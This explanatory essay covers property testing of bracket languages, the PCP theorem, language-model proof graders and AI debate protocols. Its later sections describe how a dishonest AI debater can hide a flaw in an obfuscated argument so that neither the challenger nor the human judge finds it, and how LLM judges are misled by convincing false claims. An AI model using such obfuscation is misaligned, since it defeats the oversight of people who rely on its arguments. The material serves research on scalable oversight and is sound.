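Finite automata cannot check nesting, as in brackets, quotations within quotations or a proof's assumptions within assumptions. When there is only one kind of bracket, a tester can still test for correct nesting with a fixed number of reads. *Query Complexity of Testing Structured Parenthesis Languages* (Jackman, Palit and Raskhodnikova, 2026) proves that the number of reads needed is Θ(1/ε²).

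With two kinds of brackets, the number of characters a tester must read grows with the length n of the string. The string "([)]" has the right number of opening and closing brackets, but they close in the wrong order. To notice this, a tester has to read a bracket and its partner, which may be far away. *Near-Optimal Bounds for Testing Residual-String Equality and Parenthesis Languages* (Strauss, 2026) gives the history of the bounds. Alon and colleagues showed that the number grows at least as fast as log n. Michal Parnas, Dana Ron and Ronitt Rubinfeld found the first lower and upper bounds that are powers of n, and Fischer, Magniez and Starikovskaya tightened both in *Improved bounds for testing Dyck languages* (2017). In 2026, Strauss and, independently, Jackman's team raised the lower bound until it nearly matched the upper one.

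| Result for two or more kinds of bracket | Reads needed, at least | Reads sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Parnas, Ron and Rubinfeld | n^(1/11) | n^(2/3) |
| Fischer, Magniez and Starikovskaya | n^(1/5) | n^(2/5+δ), for any δ > 0 |
| Strauss; Jackman and colleagues | n^(2/5) | |

These figures are for a fixed ε and ignore constant and logarithmic factors. A tester needs about 250 reads for a million brackets and about 4,000 for a billion. If it has to choose all its positions in advance, it needs at least √n reads, or about 1,000 for a million brackets.

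Strauss explains the difficulty with two copies of a random string of bits, each with blank symbols inserted at random. In the false version, the middle third of the second copy has new random bits. A tester cannot distinguish the two versions until it reads the same original bit in the middle of both copies. But the blanks shift each bit by an unpredictable amount, about √n places, so any two positions match with probability about 1/√n. With q reads, a tester can compare at most q² pairs, so q must be at least about n^(1/4). Placing the blanks less evenly makes matches harder to find and gives the stronger bound.

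A language can be much easier to test if larger edits count as one change. Fischer, Magniez and Starikovskaya mention that when moving a block of any length counts as one change, a fixed number of reads is enough to test any context-free language, including nested brackets.

### Proofs that expose their own errors

A single false line ruins a proof, and a sample of lines will probably miss it. The PCP (probabilistically checkable proofs) theorem shows how to rewrite a proof so that a checker needs to read only a constant number of its bits, at random places. Sanjeev Arora, Carsten Lund, Rajeev Motwani, Madhu Sudan and Mario Szegedy proved it in 1992, building on work by Arora and Shmuel Safra. The rewritten proof is longer, but its length is at most polynomial in the original length. The checker always accepts a correct proof in this form. If no correct proof exists, it rejects any attempt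 with probability at least 1/2, so the chance that 20 independent tests all accept is less than one in a million.

A small version with the ferry shows how reading so little can be enough. The ferry started on the north bank, crossed on the first of three days and stayed put on the other two. Someone claims that it ended on the north bank. Let z₀ be the bank at the start and z₁, z₂ and z₃ the bank after each day, with 0 for north and 1 for south. If 1 + 1 counts as 0, the claim requires

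$$z_0=0,\quad z_0+z_1=1,\quad z_1+z_2=0,\quad z_2+z_3=0,\quad z_3=0 .$$

These five equations can't all hold. But the false log 0, 1, 1, 0 breaks only the fourth, so a checker who tests one equation at random has a 1 in 5 chance of finding the error. With 30 days, the chance would be 1 in 32.

The checker therefore requires a table instead of the log. For each of the 16 subsets of the four unknowns, the table lists the sum of the unknowns in that subset.

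1. The checker picks a random subset of the equations and adds them. The first, second and fifth add up to z₁ + z₃ = 1.
2. It looks up the entry for z₁ and z₃ and compares it with 1.

The false log passes this test, but it fails whenever the random subset includes the fourth equation, which happens half the time. In general, if any equations are false, a random subset contains an odd number of them exactly half the time, and the sum is then wrong. With 30 days, the table has about two billion entries, but the chance of a wrong sum is still one half.

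Someone might also fill in a table that doesn't come from any log. To detect this, the checker reads the entries for two random subsets of the unknowns, and the entry for the subset of unknowns that are in exactly one of them. If the table comes from a log, the first two entries add up to the third. A table that rarely fails this test matches one from a log in all but a few entries. The checker can avoid those bad entries by reading two random entries that should add up to the one it wants, instead of reading that one directly.

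Proofs in general also need products of unknowns, and the PCP theorem uses much more compact tables. These tables still work because the rewriting spreads every mistake over a large share of the text. Ordinary prose lacks this redundancy. If a report gives a vote as six to five when it was seven to four, its other pages may be the same as if the count were correct. The rewriting also starts from a formal proof, which reports and essays don't have.

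### Grading proofs in ordinary language

Language models write most of their arguments in ordinary language, and the usual checker is another language model. The checker can grade the argument as a whole or grade each step separately.

In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) try to reproduce the conditions of formal proof. A language model rewrites a proof as modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and an argument from one to the other. The model then checks each module, assuming that any others the module relies on are correct. Modules may not rely on each other in a circle. If every module is short and relies on only a few others, the amount of text per check doesn't grow with the length of the proof.

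One of their examples is a proof for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. An early lemma shows that a set cannot contain both d and −d. A later step treats the lemma as showing that all the nonzero elements have the same sign. That is a stronger claim, since the set {1, −2} satisfies the lemma but contains both a positive and a negative number. The module check catches the error because it puts the lemma's exact wording next to the step that uses it.

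They compared the module method with a single judge that read the whole proof and marked the wrong steps, using GPT-5.4 mini for both. On 200 competition proofs, both found around 90% of the wrong steps over eight runs, but the module method raised fewer false alarms. On 100 research papers with 109 known errors, the module method found significantly more of them. This fits the idea that short checks help most when the text is long.

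Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, had a model expand every step in detail, listing which facts came from the proof, which came from the literature and which were trivial. The model accepted a proof only if it could complete every step. The test had 21 research-level proofs, 10 of them invalid. A judge that assessed each proof as a whole caught eight of the 10, but false mathematical claims in a convincing format misled it on the other two. The step-level method rejected all 10 but also failed to verify three of the 11 valid proofs. One of those three relied on an unstated convention that specialists take for granted.

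With so few proofs, the difference between eight and ten may be luck. The false rejections are easier to explain, because one wrongly rejected step is enough to fail a valid proof, as with a claim split into parts. Barkallah and colleagues therefore add a final model to decide which objections are serious.

### Omitted cases and wrong conclusions

A proof about all whole numbers might cover the positive and negative ones but omit zero. Each sentence about the two cases can be correct, so a grader that looks only for wrong sentences finds no error. *Hard2Verify* (2025), which provided the 200 competition proofs, has a special rule for such omissions because missing text has no step to mark. Its annotators mark the conclusion that needed the missing case. A step-level grader can do the same if it treats "the claim holds for all whole numbers" as a separate step, with the two cases as its premises.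 Lean's kernel enforces this by rejecting any proof by cases that leaves one out.

A proof can also be valid throughout and prove the wrong statement. *ComBench* (2026), a benchmark of Olympiad-level combinatorics, sorted models' failed proofs by their main fault. In 20.0%, the model had proved or optimised the wrong statement. False lemmas, faulty induction, unjustified leaps and incomplete cases together made up 25.5%. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* describes the same fault in formal proofs by language models. Checks of the individual steps can't reveal it, but one more check that compares the last line with the problem can.

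Judges of whole proofs have all this information and often use it badly. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of university-level mathematics, found that language models graded a proof as a "bag of valid mathematical statements" and gave generous partial credit even when they identified fatal errors. In an example from *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), a student applies Hall's theorem, a result about matching people with items, to a wrongly constructed graph. The theorem is correct but irrelevant to the problem, yet a grader that adds up points item by item gives credit for it. A majority vote over several grading attempts doesn't help, because the attempts share the same bias.

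A verdict on the whole proof is also hard to act on. *ProofGap* (2026) notes that when a model translates an argument into formal language and the result fails, the cause could be an error in the argument, a bad translation or a weak proof-writing program. Checking each step separately shows the author which steps to examine.

### Arguments too long to check in full

Some arguments have too many steps for anyone to check. One proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. One system breaks its answer into smaller claims, the other picks one to challenge, and they repeat this until they reach a point small enough for the judge to decide. The judge reads only one branch of the argument, but can trust the rest if the challenger is able to find the faults.

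Barnes and Christiano tested this in *Debate update* (2020) with human debaters on physics questions and found that the challenger often could not find the fault. A dishonest debater could build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither knew where the error was. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated argument problem.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that a quick test shows to be composite, although nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but would have to factor the number to know which. If the dishonest debater instead splits the range into a million intervals and claims that each contains no factor, at most a few of these claims are false, and a judge who checks some at random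 will almost certainly pick only true ones.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would fool a judge in practice, because the honest argument looks so different. Honest and dishonest physics arguments were harder to tell apart. To build a physics argument, the debater repeatedly adds a claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. After many such claims, a debater with a wrong answer has probably included several false ones without knowing which. Honest arguments were also long, with about 30 claims in trees less than half complete, and a single error could ruin them too.

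Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough to be wrong only when it has many flaws. Property testing has the same limit. Writing out every step often doesn't solve this. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument that is short for an AI may be far too long for it to write out in a form that people can check.

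### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the task of the second debater, the estimator. The prover still splits a claim into q smaller ones, but the estimator no longer has to find the false one and only gives a probability for each. The prover then has to pick a claim whose probability is wrong and state whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim.

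Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true claim, for which the estimate is off by only 0.1. After another such round, the error is 0.01. The prover's reward depends on the size of the error, so hiding a flaw from both sides earns it very little reward.

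An honest prover needs an argument that survives some doubt about its parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a step ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. For example, suppose two thirds of studies find a drug effective, and the conclusion is that most do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that conclusion, so ρ is 4.

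With d levels of splitting, they prove two guarantees. An honest prover that can answer all the smaller claims and has a ρ-stable argument receives an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does. And for every prover there is an estimator, not much larger, that limits the prover's average payoff to

$$\frac{\text{share of questions the prover answers correctly}}{\rho^{\,d+1}}+\eta ,$$

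where η is an error that more computation can reduce. A prover that is right 60% of the time therefore gets little more than 60% of the payoff guaranteed to an honest one. An earlier version of the paper had an error in this theorem because of how it defined stability, and the version of July 2026 corrects it.

The estimator's size grows with 2^(3q), which is about a billion for ten claims, so each split can have only a few parts. With ρ = 4 and five levels, the honest payoff may be as small as 1/4,096, and η must be even smaller for the guarantee to be meaningful.

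The protocol also rejects some correct arguments, because it can't distinguish fragile arguments that are right from fragile ones that are wrong. Mathematical proofs are as fragile as possible. If a conclusion depends on all q claims in the argument, ρ equals q, its largest possible value, and the protocol isn't guaranteed to take less work than checking every step.
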